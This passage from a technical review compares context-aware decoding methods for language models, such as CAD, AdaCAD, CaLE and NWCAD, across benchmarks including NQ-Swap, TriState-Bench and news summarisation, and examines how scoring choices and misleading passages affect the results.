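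**CaLE** does not use subtraction. Yuan and colleagues, who also developed COIECD, based it on the finding that information from the context can peak before the last layer. In an example from *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025), the context supports "Google", which is the top token at layer 26, but the model answers "Apple". If DoLa selected that layer, it would penalise "Google".

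Context-aware layer enhancement (CaLE) finds the layer with the most information from the context and strengthens it. It either multiplies that layer's hidden state by 3 or 5, or adds the hidden state again to the layers that follow. The supervised version picks the layer by accuracy on 500 validation questions. When there are no labelled answers, CaLE picks the layer whose hidden states change most when the context is present.

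On CounterFact, a set of altered facts, Llama 2 7B scored 54.3 with ordinary decoding and 63.7 with CAD. Reading the answer from the best earlier layer (early exit) gave 70.8, and multiplying that layer's hidden state gave 75.0. For Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding scores were 57.7, 66.9, 67.5 and 73.9. Early exit beat the full network on both models, which is direct evidence against assuming that later layers predict better, at least for facts in the context. The comparison favours CaLE somewhat, because its layer was chosen using labelled examples and CAD used none.

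### Compared with context contrast

| Method | What it subtracts | Extra computation | What it strengthens |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | The prediction without the context | A second run that omits the context | Whatever the context made more likely |
| DoLa | An early layer's prediction from the same run | 1 to 8 per cent more time per token | Whatever forms late, from either source |
| DeCoRe | The prediction of a copy with masked retrieval heads | A second run over the whole input | Whatever depends on copying from the input |
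| CLeHe | An uncertain layer's prediction without the documents | A run for each document and one without; 16 to 18 per cent more time per token when run in parallel | Whatever the documents made more likely |
| CaLE | Nothing | Very little once the layer is known | Whatever the chosen layer represents |

DoLa adds little computation because the model computes the early layers anyway. DeCoRe takes more computation than CAD when the context is long, because its masked copy also has to process the context. For the 800-token article discussed earlier, DeCoRe processes 1,760 tokens, compared with 960 for CAD. DoLa, DeCoRe and CaLE also need access to the model's internals, which even an interface that returns complete probabilities does not provide.

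CAD does not help when a model must answer from memory, without a document. DoLa can in principle help by bringing out a fact that the model has learned but ranks too low. It cannot supply a fact the model never learned, and Chuang and colleagues note that it cannot correct misinformation from training. A document in the context can supply missing facts and correct false ones, but DoLa cannot distinguish the document's contribution from that of the model's memory.

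Because CaLE changes the hidden states and CAD changes the final probabilities, a decoder can use both. For Llama 3.1 8B on CounterFact, the combination scored 77.7, compared with 73.9 for CaLE alone. But on the questions where the context agreed with the model's memory, adding CAD to the version of CaLE that repeats the hidden state lowered the score from 92.5 to 86.3.

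## What the gains on swapped-fact tests and summaries show

The best-known results for CAD come from summaries of news articles and from NQ-Swap and MemoTrap, two tests in which the prompt contradicts what a model has learned. On both tests, CAD improved the score of every model that Shi and colleagues tried, almost quadrupling it in one case. How much these gains matter depends on which answers are scored as correct in each test.

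### How NQ-Swap and MemoTrap work

Longpre and colleagues built NQ-Swap in 2021 by swapping the answers in passages from Natural Questions, as Shi and colleagues describe. The set has about 4,000 questions, and a model scores a point for each answer that exactly matches the replacement. Wang and colleagues give the example of a question about how many episodes the fourth season of *Chicago Fire* has. In the altered passage, the answer is 10 instead of 23, so only "10" scores the point.

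The passages in NQ-Swap contradict the original answer, but the test does not establish whether a given model remembers that answer, remembers a different one or has no firm memory at all. Without a passage, for example, Llama 3 70B answered the *Chicago Fire* question with "22", which matched neither the true answer nor the one in the altered passage.

MemoTrap, the proverb test by Liu and Liu (2023), also uses exact match. Ending "Better late than" with "early", as the prompt asks, contradicts no fact, so following the context gives the right answer, whereas in NQ-Swap it gives a factually false one.

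### The 2023 gains and the re-tests

The table gives the exact-match percentages Shi and colleagues report for the larger model in each family, first under ordinary decoding and then under CAD at α = 1.

| Model | MemoTrap | NQ-Swap | Natural Questions, original passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 28.4 → 41.0 | 14.7 → 29.0 | 29.4 → 35.5 |
| GPT-Neo 20B | 37.1 → 57.3 | 16.1 → 36.8 | 22.8 → 32.1 |
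| LLaMA 30B | 25.8 → 50.6 | 9.6 → 37.7 | 23.8 → 34.0 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 82.0 → 88.7 | 73.0 → 77.1 | 85.5 → 82.5 |

FLAN-T5, the only one of the four models tuned to follow instructions, gained much less than the others because it already gave the altered answer 73 per cent of the time.

The last column suggests that reliance on memory was not the only reason for LLaMA's low scores. Even when the passage was unaltered and contained the right answer, LLaMA 30B's output matched that answer only 23.8 per cent of the time, and CAD added 10 points. Some of the 28 points LLaMA 30B gained on NQ-Swap may therefore have come from extracting answers better, whether or not the passage conflicted with its memory. FLAN-T5 had been trained on Natural Questions, so it had already learned what kind of answer counts as correct.

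Shi and colleagues also tested seven sizes of OPT and found that the gains on both conflict tests grew with model size. They took this as a sign that larger models rely more on memory. But on NQ-Swap, the largest model, 30B, gained 14.3 points, less than the 18.1 points gained by the 13B model.

Wang and colleagues repeated the test on newer models, with an instruction to use only the references supplied.

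| Model | Base: ordinary | Base: CAD | Base: AdaCAD | Instruct: ordinary | Instruct: CAD | Instruct: AdaCAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 54.9 | 80.4 | 67.8 | 50.2 | 71.2 | 57.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 47.8 | 77.9 | 62.3 | 60.9 | 71.2 | 67.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 55.7 | 81.3 | 70.1 | 59.2 | 66.4 | 60.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9 | 66.9 | 67.3 | 64.7 | 67.9 | 64.0 |

CAD improved all eight models, by 10 to 30 points on the four base versions but only 3 to 21 on the four instruction-tuned ones. The gap between CAD and ordinary decoding narrowed because, after instruction tuning, three of the four models did better under ordinary decoding and three of the four did worse under CAD.

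In a smaller comparison using the base version of Llama 3 70B, apparently on 500 questions, ordinary decoding scored 51.6, CAD 79.6, AdaCAD 62.8 and COIECD 50.8. AdaCAD's middling score fits its tendency to amplify too little when a passage has had little effect on the model's predictions. COIECD scored slightly below ordinary decoding, which is expected if its test detects uncertainty between candidates but misses confident memories.

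### Obedience and accuracy

In NQ-Swap, an answer is scored as correct if it repeats a false fact planted in the passage. CAD raised Llama 3 70B's score from 51.6 to 79.6 per cent, which means the model repeated the planted error in 28 more of every 100 cases. This would count as a serious failure if someone had slipped the same passages into a search index.

TriState-Bench, a benchmark by Jiang and colleagues, scores correction, resistance and agreement cases separately. The resistance and agreement cases use the same questions with different passages. In the resistance cases, the benchmark replaces the right answer in the passage with another of the same type, much as NQ-Swap does, but the model gets the point for giving the original answer. One passage says that John Adams served as the first president of the United States, and a model that answers "Adams" gets no point, though it would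 under NQ-Swap's rule. No decoder can do well under both rules when the model knows the original answer, so CAD's high scores on NQ-Swap and its resistance scores of below 1 per cent reflect the same behaviour. The gain on NQ-Swap measures how closely the model follows the context, which is evidence of accuracy only where the context is known to be right.

NQ-Swap is a defensible substitute for facts that have changed since training. Swapping names is easier than collecting thousands of recent changes that a given model has missed, and a decoder has no direct way to tell a forged passage from a recent one. But swapped passages often keep details from the original. The Adams passage gives Adams's dates of birth and death but Washington's term of office, 1789 to 1797. Such contradictions may make a model less likely to follow the passage than it would a genuine, consistent update, so NQ-Swap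 may exaggerate how much help a model needs.

### When the passage is true and the memory is wrong

The correction cases in TriState-Bench test the situation that Shi and colleagues designed CAD for. For each model, Jiang and colleagues sampled 400 facts that the model got wrong without context and paired each one with a passage based on web search results that contained the right answer. The table gives exact match, with F1 in brackets.

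| Model | Ordinary | CAD, α = 1 | AdaCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 59.5 (70.8) | 21.8 (41.1) | 51.5 (64.2) |
| Llama 2 13B | 86.5 (90.8) | 66.0 (75.7) | 85.3 (89.8) |
| Mistral 7B | 91.3 (94.8) | 70.5 (78.5) | 91.0 (94.3) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.5 (93.3) | 25.8 (49.7) | 81.3 (87.5) |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 92.5 (96.0) | 60.8 (75.4) | 91.8 (95.1) |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 77.0 (85.3) | 50.2 (68.8) | 78.5 (86.7) |
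| Mistral 7B Instruct | 81.0 (87.4) | 75.3 (83.3) | 84.8 (90.0) |

CAD lowered the score of every model in the table. Llama 3 8B, which had gained 30 points on NQ-Swap, lost 38 here. AdaCAD beat ordinary decoding on only two models, both instruction-tuned.

Part of the explanation may be how strongly the model remembers the answer that the passage contradicts. Many of NQ-Swap's original answers are facts that people commonly search for, and a model may remember them strongly. In the correction cases, the model has failed to recall the right answer, often perhaps because it never learned much about the subject, and it then follows a clear passage without CAD. Jiang and colleagues did not measure how confident the wrong answers were. Ordinary decoding already scored 77 to 93 per cent for most models, so CAD had little room to improve on it. This explains the lack of improvement, but not the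 losses of 20 points or more.

CAD can lose a right answer when the passage raises another token's probability by a larger factor. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* gives the example of a question about who voices the T. rex in the film *The Good Dinosaur*. The model answered "Arlen Ness" from memory. The passage named Sam Elliott, and ordinary decoding gave that answer, but CAD, AdaCAD and CoCoA all answered "Woody Harrelson", a name that does not occur in the part of the passage that the paper prints. If the passage raised "Elliott" from 0.10 to 0.50 and "Harrelson" from 0.005 to 0.20 (invented numbers), their probabilities would grow by factors of 5 and 40. At α = 1, CAD multiplies each factor by the new probability, which gives scores of 2.5 and 8, so "Harrelson" would win. Such large factors are most likely when a model knows little about a subject, because it then gives the relevant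 names very small probabilities without the passage.

Scoring also contributes. Exact match allows no extra words, and Jiang and colleagues trace much of CAD's loss to answers that run on or break off early. F1 penalizes extra words only slightly less. A correct one-word answer in a 20-word sentence gets an F1 of about 0.10. The results for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, which I left out of the table, show how much the form of an answer can affect its score.

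The model answered in full sentences, so its exact match under ordinary decoding was only 1.3 per cent. CAD raised this to 6.5 per cent while F1 stayed at about 28, so the apparent gain is mostly a change in phrasing. Checking whether the right name appears anywhere in the answer would measure CAD's factual errors better. Jiang and colleagues used this kind of match to determine what each model knew, but they report only exact match and F1 for the tests.

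Differences in set-up probably matter too, although the prompts were worded almost identically. Both groups told the models to answer "using only the references", but one put the passage before the instruction and the other put it after. Both also used much the same 3,200 or so questions from Natural Questions, with the original passages. CAD lowered Llama 3 8B's score from 44.6 to 36.0 in Wang and colleagues' tests and from 31.6 to 14.8 in Jiang and colleagues'. Llama 2 13B lost 6 points in Wang and colleagues' tests and 16 in Jiang and colleagues'. The larger losses in the second set-up could be due to the order of the prompt or the way each program extracts the answer from the model's output.

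Neither group ran both NQ-Swap and the correction cases, so the effects of memory, scoring and set-up can't be separated. The correction scores are good evidence that a clear, true passage usually needs no amplification, but weaker evidence about how often CAD gets the fact itself wrong.

### How far models follow the context without help

LLaMA 30B gave the altered answer 9.6 per cent of the time in 2023, and the newer models in Wang and colleagues' tests did so 48 to 65 per cent of the time. The prompts also changed, so the improvement cannot be credited to the models alone. Even for the same model, Llama 3 70B Instruct, Gema and colleagues measured 76.1 per cent under ordinary decoding, while Wang and colleagues measured 59.2 per cent. This 17-point difference is about twice what CAD added in either study.

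Exact match on NQ-Swap counts an answer as a miss whether it is the remembered answer, some other wrong name, or the passage's name with a few extra words. A score of 60 per cent therefore doesn't show that the model reverted to memory in the other 40 per cent. The resistance cases suggest that models follow the passage much more often than that. Base models that could give the true answer from memory gave it only 1 to 5 per cent of the time under ordinary decoding once a short passage contradicted it.

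Models follow indirect evidence less reliably. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* includes a set of questions that models got wrong without context, each with a passage meant to help. Some of these passages only hint at the answer, such as one about *The Good Dinosaur* which says that Sam Elliott's voice "would fit the prehistoric world". On a sample of 100 such questions, the passages raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score from 8 to 64 per cent under ordinary decoding. A better decoder could have improved on this, but the paper's own method scored 62.

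The same paper tested two commercial models, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2, with and without passages. Helpful passages corrected wrong answers, and distracting ones made right answers wrong. The test could not include CAD because OpenAI does not expose these models' logits. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, and stronger models may handle passages differently. Commercial models also follow a text less reliably when it contradicts well-known facts throughout. GPT-4o, for example, scored lower on He and colleagues' altered biographies.

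### Contrast compared with a plain instruction

A user can tell a model in the prompt to follow a document. According to Wang and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues showed in 2023 that carefully designed prompts make models significantly more faithful to their context, and prompting can be combined with decoding methods. Shi and colleagues objected that such prompts work only on large instruction-tuned models, such as OpenAI's text-davinci-003, whereas CAD works on any model whose logits are available. This objection was stronger in 2023, when many researchers were still working with base models.

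Wang and colleagues gave their models a short instruction to use only the references, and CAD still added 10 to 30 points on the base versions. It added 7 and 3 points on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 70B and Mistral 7B, which are closer to what people use. A more forceful prompt might have closed these smaller gaps, but they did not try one. They also did not run the models without the instruction to measure its effect.

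The comparison also attributes to CAD some of the effect of the instruction to rely on the passage. The run without context begins "Answer the following question" and omits both the passage and that instruction. CAD amplifies whatever differs between the two runs, so it strengthens the instruction along with the passage, as it strengthens the instruction in MemoTrap. A fair comparison would keep the instruction in both runs as far as possible, and test the instruction and the contrast separately and together.

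### News summaries

Following the context is a more suitable standard for summaries, because a summary should report what the article says even if the article is mistaken. Shi and colleagues tested CAD on two collections of news articles, CNN-DM and XSum, using three automatic measures. ROUGE-L counts word sequences shared with a human summary, BERT-Precision compares meaning, and FactKB is a classifier that estimates whether a summary is consistent with its article. With α at 0.5, CAD improved all eight models on both collections by all three measures. For LLaMA 30B on CNN-DM, ROUGE-L rose from 25.8 to 31.8 and FactKB from 76.8 to 87.8. On XSum, its FactKB score rose from 47.7 to 66.4. The gains were smaller for FLAN-T5 11B, whose FactKB score rose from 90.4 to 93.1 on CNN-DM and from 29.8 to 35.0 on XSum.

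The baseline in these experiments was nucleus sampling, which occasionally picks an unlikely word. In a news summary, that word may be a wrong name or number. CAD can reduce this risk without drawing on the article any more heavily. At α = 0.5, it raises the with-context probabilities to the power 1.5 and divides them by the square root of the no-context ones. If the no-context probabilities are about equal, the division makes no difference, and only the power affects the result. Three words with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 then get 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Lowering the temperature, a standard setting that controls how random the output is, to 0.67 gives the same result.

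How much this matters is suggested by a comparison that Wang and colleagues made on CNN-DM with Llama 3 70B. ROUGE-L was 17.5 with nucleus sampling and 23.5 with greedy decoding, a difference as large as CAD's gain for LLaMA 30B. (The greedy figure is identical to COIECD's in their main results, where ordinary greedy decoding scores 24.9, so one of the labels may be wrong.)

Xu reproduced the gains with eight models, again using sampling, with α set to 0.3. On CNN-DM, ROUGE-L rose for all eight and FactKB for six. On XSum, FactKB rose for all eight, from 50.1 to 58.0 on average, while ROUGE-L rose for five and fell for three.

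Xu also tested summaries that answer a question, but on these FactKB rose while ROUGE-L fell. On Debatepedia, a collection of debates, average FactKB rose from 32.7 to 38.1 and average ROUGE-L fell from 13.8 to 13.1. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, FactKB rose from 89.1 to 91.7 and ROUGE-L fell from 24.0 to 23.4. Some trade-offs were larger than these averages, such as for FLAN-T5 11B on Debatepedia, which gained 9 points on FactKB and lost 4 on ROUGE-L. Xu suggests that the human summaries in these sets use freer wording, so a model that keeps closer to the document moves away from them. The FactKB gains also need some caution, because Shi and colleagues chose the classifier for its good agreement with human judges on CNN-DM and XSum, which does not establish that it works for debates or medicine.

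### Summaries under greedy decoding

Wang and colleagues used greedy decoding for every method to remove randomness. They measured consistency with the document using AlignScore, another automatic judge. They added TofuEval, a test in which models write short summaries of particular topics in interviews and meetings. About three quarters of the topics are central to the document and the rest are marginal. Each cell gives the AlignScore for ordinary decoding, then for CAD at α = 0.5.

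| Model | CNN-DM | XSum | TofuEval, main topics | TofuEval, marginal topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 87.3 → 89.0 | 85.2 → 82.4 | 72.5 → 84.0 | 46.2 → 69.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 90.3 → 91.4 | 83.7 → 86.9 | 73.5 → 86.8 | 51.6 → 72.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 91.4 → 91.0 | 85.3 → 84.3 | 81.6 → 87.3 | 61.2 → 73.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.8 → 90.6 | 58.8 → 84.9 | 68.6 → 67.6 | 45.8 → 67.5 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 88.2 → 88.5 | 82.4 → 86.5 | 80.2 → 79.6 | 73.5 → 80.8 |

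On CNN-DM, CAD changed scores by less than two points, except with Mistral 7B. ROUGE-L for Llama 3 70B fell from 24.9 to 24.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that the effect was small because the models may have seen some of the articles before, in which case their memory would agree with the document. They found several CNN-DM articles in a public collection of training text. But this would also apply to the older models that gained so much under sampling, so the change of baseline probably explains more of the difference.

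The gains on TofuEval are harder to dismiss. All five models improved by 7 to 23 points on marginal topics, although two dropped by about a point on main topics. A meeting contains little about a marginal topic, so a model is more likely to fill the gap with general knowledge, which CAD's subtraction is meant to reduce.

AlignScore can reward copying, since a sentence taken word for word from the document is fully supported. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a model had to summarise what was said about "Fiscal Year 2016" at a city council meeting on air pollution. With CAD, the model copied an agenda item from the transcript, then continued in the same style and invented a speech by the city manager. With AdaCAD, it wrote a single sentence saying that the council had received and filed the budget report. AdaCAD scored higher than CAD on CNN-DM with all five models. On TofuEval, it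 scored higher with three models, the same with one and lower with one.

### Longer answers

In 2026, *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* extended the comparison to ExpertQA, a set of questions with long answers curated by experts. Its method, NWCAD, came first on TofuEval with all three open-weight models tested. On ExpertQA, it beat ordinary decoding and the contrastive methods on ROUGE-L and on BERTScore precision, which compares meaning. NWCAD seldom uses contrast, at least in question answering, so its lead in longer texts is little evidence for amplifying the context throughout. Both ExpertQA measures compare an answer with the expert's version, so an answer can score higher for similar wording, and neither directly measures whether its claims are true.

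## What is lost when the context is redundant, irrelevant or wrong

Every passage in NQ-Swap contains the answer scored as correct, so the test cannot show the harm of relying too much on a passage. In practice, passages may also repeat what the model has already learned, be only loosely related to the question, or be wrong. Amplifying the influence of such passages can make the model miss questions it would otherwise have answered correctly.

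### When the passage repeats what the model knows

Wang and colleagues found that CAD at α = 1 lowered Llama 3 70B's score from 88.2 to 64.0 per cent on NQ-Synth, where every passage contains the model's own answer. The model scored 83.6 per cent with COIECD and 86.4 per cent with AdaCAD. CAD's loss fits their finding that it reorders the top-ranked tokens about as much on NQ-Synth as on NQ-Swap.

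The test measures only whether a decoder leaves the model's own answer unchanged. That answer can be false, as "22" is for the *Chicago Fire* question.

CAD gained 28.0 points on NQ-Swap and lost 24.2 on NQ-Synth, so on a mixture of the two sets it would beat ordinary decoding only if more than roughly 46 per cent of the passages conflicted with memory. AdaCAD gained 11.2 points and lost 1.8, so its threshold is only 14 per cent. CAD would beat AdaCAD above 57 per cent. These figures follow NQ-Swap in counting an answer as correct when it repeats an altered fact from the passage.

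CAD can reject an answer that both the passage and the model's memory support. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the more memory favours an answer, the less room its probability has to rise. Suppose the passage raises the right answer from 0.80 to 0.90 and a rival from 0.002 to 0.05 (invented numbers). The right answer has grown by a factor of 1.125 and the rival by a factor of 25. With α = 1, CAD multiplies each factor by the new probability, giving scores of 1.01 and 1.25. It therefore picks the rival, even though the right answer is still 18 times more probable given the passage. AdaCAD would set α to about 0.06 here, far below the 0.93 at which the rival overtakes the right answer.

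An example in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* seems to show this effect. The question was who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. The model's memory and the passage both supported the correct answer, Michael Gambon, and ordinary decoding produced it. But CAD, AdaCAD and CoCoA all answered "Richard Harris", the first actor. The printed part of the passage does not name Harris, but it mentions the first actor's death, which presumably made his name more likely.

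Jiang and colleagues measured the same situation with true answers, using the agreement cases of TriState-Bench, where the model knows the answer and the passage states it correctly. The table gives exact-match scores for the base models.

| Model | No passage | Ordinary | CAD, α = 1 | COIECD | AdaCAD | ARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0 | 64.8 | 21.3 | 35.0 | 48.5 | 76.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 71.8 | 82.8 | 25.0 | 72.8 | 83.3 | 82.0 |
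| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.3 | 86.0 | 36.3 | 56.8 | 82.3 | 88.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.3 | 93.8 | 72.5 | 84.0 | 93.3 | 93.8 |

CAD lowered scores by 21 to 58 points. Instruction tuning did not prevent this, since Llama 3 8B Instruct fell from 89.8 to 53.3 and Llama 2 13B Chat from 73.0 to 25.2. Adding a correct passage lowered the score of the base Llama 3 8B by 26 points even under ordinary decoding. A passage that contains the answer can hardly have removed the model's knowledge of it, so much of that drop must come from how the model worded or ended its replies. This probably also explains part of the drop with CAD.

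Differences in wording do not explain all of the loss. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* includes a set of passages that restate the right answer, and GPT-4o-mini judged the replies by their meaning. CAD lowered the share of correct answers from 89.6 to 75.6 per cent with Llama 3.1 8B, from 92.8 to 67.6 with the 70B model and from 87.9 to 79.0 with Mistral's Ministral 3 8B. AdaCAD stayed within one percentage point of ordinary decoding on all three. The models could not answer some of these questions without the passages, so the set is not purely redundant, but CAD plainly lost the answer itself in many cases.

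### Ordinary question sets

A model can answer only some real questions from memory. Yuan and colleagues identified these by testing each model before giving it the passage. They call a question conflicting if the model could not answer it from memory. The table gives exact match scores for Llama 2 13B, except for StrategyQA, where it gives accuracy because the answers are yes or no.

| Question set | Conflicting: ordinary | CAD | COIECD | Non-conflicting: ordinary | CAD | COIECD |
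|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 38.5 | 40.5 | 39.9 | 73.1 | 67.5 | 72.4 |
| SQuAD | 48.8 | 51.6 | 52.0 | 80.5 | 78.5 | 80.7 |
| StrategyQA | 57.4 | 77.3 | 80.3 | 96.5 | 89.3 | 90.8 |

Judging from the overall score on Natural Questions, about 77 per cent of its questions fell into the conflicting group. This group is broadly defined and includes questions on which the model had no firm belief for the passage to contradict. CAD gained 2.1 points on this larger group but lost 5.6 on the smaller one, so its overall score was only slightly higher, at 46.8 against 46.5. StrategyQA's questions are yes-or-no, so a model that is wrong must favour the opposite answer and the conflict is real. CAD gained 20 points there.

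The results differ between models. With FLAN-T5 3B on Natural Questions, CAD lost 5.8 points on conflicting questions and 16.5 on non-conflicting ones, while COIECD gained slightly on both. With OPT 6.7B, CAD gained on both, but under 1 per cent of the questions counted as non-conflicting because OPT could answer so few correctly from memory. Ranking plausible tokens by the difference alone, as Li and colleagues did, was riskier than CAD. On the non-conflicting SQuAD questions, Llama 2 13B lost 11.9 points with this method and 2.0 with CAD.

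Yuan and colleagues also varied the share of conflicting questions. When the conflicts came from altered passages, CAD started well below ordinary decoding and improved as their share grew, but it showed no such improvement when the conflicts came from real questions. They conclude that tests on altered passages alone cannot establish how well a decoder works, which is a fair criticism of relying on NQ-Swap.

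Wang and colleagues' main results support it. The table below shows the change in exact match relative to ordinary decoding, averaged over their four base models and the four instruction-tuned versions. PopQA contains questions about little-known subjects, HotpotQA contains questions that require combining several documents, and TabMWP contains school mathematics problems about tables.

| Question set | CAD, base | AdaCAD, base | CAD, instruction-tuned | AdaCAD, instruction-tuned |
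|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | −11.7 | +1.8 | +1.0 | +0.3 |
| TriviaQA | −37.9 | −1.2 | −4.5 | +0.8 |
| PopQA | −9.0 | +0.6 | −1.7 | +0.2 |
| HotpotQA | −14.0 | −0.5 | −2.0 | −0.1 |
| TabMWP | −20.4 | +0.3 | −3.0 | −0.5 |

CAD's largest loss is on TriviaQA, where the base models scored 80 to 90 per cent under ordinary decoding. If the models already knew many of those answers, the context could raise the answers' probabilities only slightly, which would hurt CAD most on this dataset. TabMWP needs a different explanation, because a model can't have memorised the answer to a problem such as finding the mean number of coins held by several friends listed in a table. Without the table, the model can only guess a number, and CAD subtracts that guess from the prediction the model makes with the table.

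AdaCAD avoids nearly all of these losses, but it gains little outside NQ-Swap. Wang and colleagues report that it beats ordinary decoding by an average of 2.4 points on the base models when NQ-Swap is included. On the other five sets the gain is 0.2 points. AdaCAD is much safer than CAD for someone who has to use contrast, but these scores give little reason to prefer it to ordinary decoding for everyday questions.

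How much CAD hurts an instruction-tuned model is uncertain. Wang and colleagues found that it lowered Llama 3 8B Instruct's score on HotpotQA from 39.7 to 37.3. Jiang and colleagues tested the same model on the same questions and found a drop from 8.7 to 1.3. The model's knowledge can't explain why its scores with ordinary decoding, 39.7 and 8.7, differ so much between the studies. The difference most likely comes from the form of the answers.

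In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, whether CAD appears to help or hurt depends on the scoring method. When Llama 3.1 8B was given only the supporting HotpotQA documents, CAD raised exact match from 43.4 to 53.6 but lowered the score given by GPT-4o-mini as a grader from 86.4 to 80.0. The same happened on TabMWP. Exact match can therefore rise because the answers are better formatted, even when fewer of them are right.

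These ordinary sets have a further limitation. For most of them, Wang and colleagues used the reference passages supplied with the set, and for PopQA they kept only questions for which a search had found a passage containing the answer. A search system in real use also returns passages that don't contain the answer.

### Irrelevant and distracting passages

Yuan and colleagues tested Llama 2 13B with real search results on questions it could not answer from memory. With the top passage from an automatic retriever, the model answered 16.8 per cent correctly under ordinary decoding, 16.2 under CAD and 16.8 under COIECD. With an ideal filter that removed the irrelevant passages, the scores were 34.9, 34.1 and 35.8. They describe CAD as considerably worse than ordinary decoding on the unfiltered passages, but the difference is 0.6 points. The test could not have shown much harm from bad passages,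 because the model already failed these questions without any passage.

*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* tests for that kind of harm. Its distractor passages contain something of the same type as the answer, such as a nearby year, but not the answer itself. An automatic check confirmed that 99.3 per cent of them leave out the right answer. The paper treats these passages as uninformative. That description fits the one about relations with China, which mentions an announcement in 1978, but other passages support a false answer. For example, when asked when the Articles of Confederation took effect, the model should say March 1, 1781, but the distractor says that it took until 1780 to ratify them and put the new government into operation. A model that replies "1780" has read that passage correctly.

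The NWCAD paper's best-known results come from three filtered subsets of 300 questions each. The subsets for restated and distractor passages contain only questions that the model answered correctly and confidently without any passage, with a gap of at least 0.8 between the two most likely tokens throughout the start of the answer. The subset for helpful passages contains questions that the model got wrong alone and right with the passage under ordinary decoding. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average over the three subsets was 46.6 for CAD, 58.1 for CoCoA, 71.7 for AdaCAD and 90.5 for NWCAD.

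The filter favours NWCAD. NWCAD's first rule keeps the memory's token when the gap is at least 0.30 and the divergence is small, so it is most likely to protect questions with a gap of 0.8. The researchers also chose the thresholds on these same subsets with this model. For the distractor subset alone, two tables give different scores at the same settings, 89.4 and 79.4. The lower figure is more believable because, according to a caption, the full method can do worse on distractors than its first rule alone, which scored 87.6.

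Without the filter, the advantage is much less clear. In an ablation on 100 unfiltered distractor questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 50 per cent without a passage. With a passage, it scored 29 under ordinary decoding and 31 with NWCAD, which thus recovered 2 of the 21 points lost. But a larger unfiltered run gives 66.0 for the same model and method, and two sets of runs that varied the thresholds give about 30 and 47 at the default values. The paper does not explain the differences.

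The next table shows the larger run, scored by exact match and by GPT-4o-mini.

| Model | Scoring | No passage | Ordinary | CAD | AdaCAD | NWCAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Exact match | 60.4 | 36.2 | 11.4 | 31.4 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o-mini | 40.8 | 51.3 | 32.5 | 48.5 | 52.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Exact match | 44.0 | 36.4 | 26.6 | 30.4 | 46.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o-mini | 58.4 | 57.8 | 29.8 | 54.8 | 62.2 |
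| Ministral 3 8B | Exact match | 36.2 | 34.2 | 19.8 | 33.4 | 40.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | GPT-4o-mini | 41.4 | 52.8 | 41.0 | 53.2 | 55.8 |

The first two rows are hard to reconcile. Without a passage, the score is 60.4 under exact match but 40.8 under a judge that accepts different wordings, and such a judge should not give lower scores than exact match. The two runs may cover different numbers of questions, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of about 20 points.

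The effect of the distractors under ordinary decoding also depends on how answers are scored. They lower all three models' exact-match scores, but they raise the judge's scores for two models by about 11 points and barely change the third's. Some distractors may help a model recall the right answer, or the judge may be too lenient with near misses.

CAD scores 10 to 28 points below ordinary decoding in every row, so its disadvantage does not depend on the scoring method. NWCAD scores above ordinary decoding in every row, but by only 1 to 4 points when GPT-4o-mini is the scorer. That is still useful for a method meant to do no harm, but it is far from the near-complete protection that the filtered subsets suggest.

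### When the passage is false

CAD can also turn a right answer into a wrong one, as the Argentina example shows if we keep its numbers and change the labels. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.70 and "Lyon" 0.20 from memory, and a misleading passage changes these to 0.50 and 0.40. Ordinary greedy decoding still answers "Paris". CAD at α = 1 gives "Lyon" 0.64 and "Paris" 0.28, and any α above 0.22 makes "Lyon" the top answer.

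AdaCAD's strength of 0.04 is too low to cause this error, so it keeps "Paris", just as it was too low to correct "Two". ARR and NWCAD also keep "Paris", for the same reasons that they kept "Two". A rule that uses only these two distributions has to treat both questions alike, so it will be right about one country and wrong about the other.

When Jiang and colleagues gave real models a passage naming Lyon, the passage had a much larger effect than in this example, and ordinary decoding alone produced the wrong answer. The resistance cases in TriState-Bench show how often this happens. The table gives exact match for the base models, with 400 questions each.

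| Model | No passage | Ordinary | CAD, α = 1 | AdaCAD | ARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 91.5 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 33.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 71.8 | 5.3 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 22.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 15.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.3 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 17.0 |

(The scores without a passage fall short of 100 because Jiang and colleagues counted a fact as known if the right name appeared anywhere in the answer, while exact match allows no extra words.)

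Over all 1,600 questions, the models gave 1,327 exact answers without a passage, 50 with the false passage under ordinary decoding, and 7 with the same passage under CAD. The false passage therefore caused nearly all of the loss, and CAD removed most of the few exact answers that remained. Jiang and colleagues correctly describe the contrastive methods as collapsing on these cases, but ordinary decoding also collapses on them.

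CAD should do the most additional harm when a passage makes a wrong answer more likely but not certain, as in the invented Paris example. The distractor results are consistent with this. By exact match, Llama 3.1 8B kept 36 per cent of answers right with ordinary decoding and 11 per cent with CAD.

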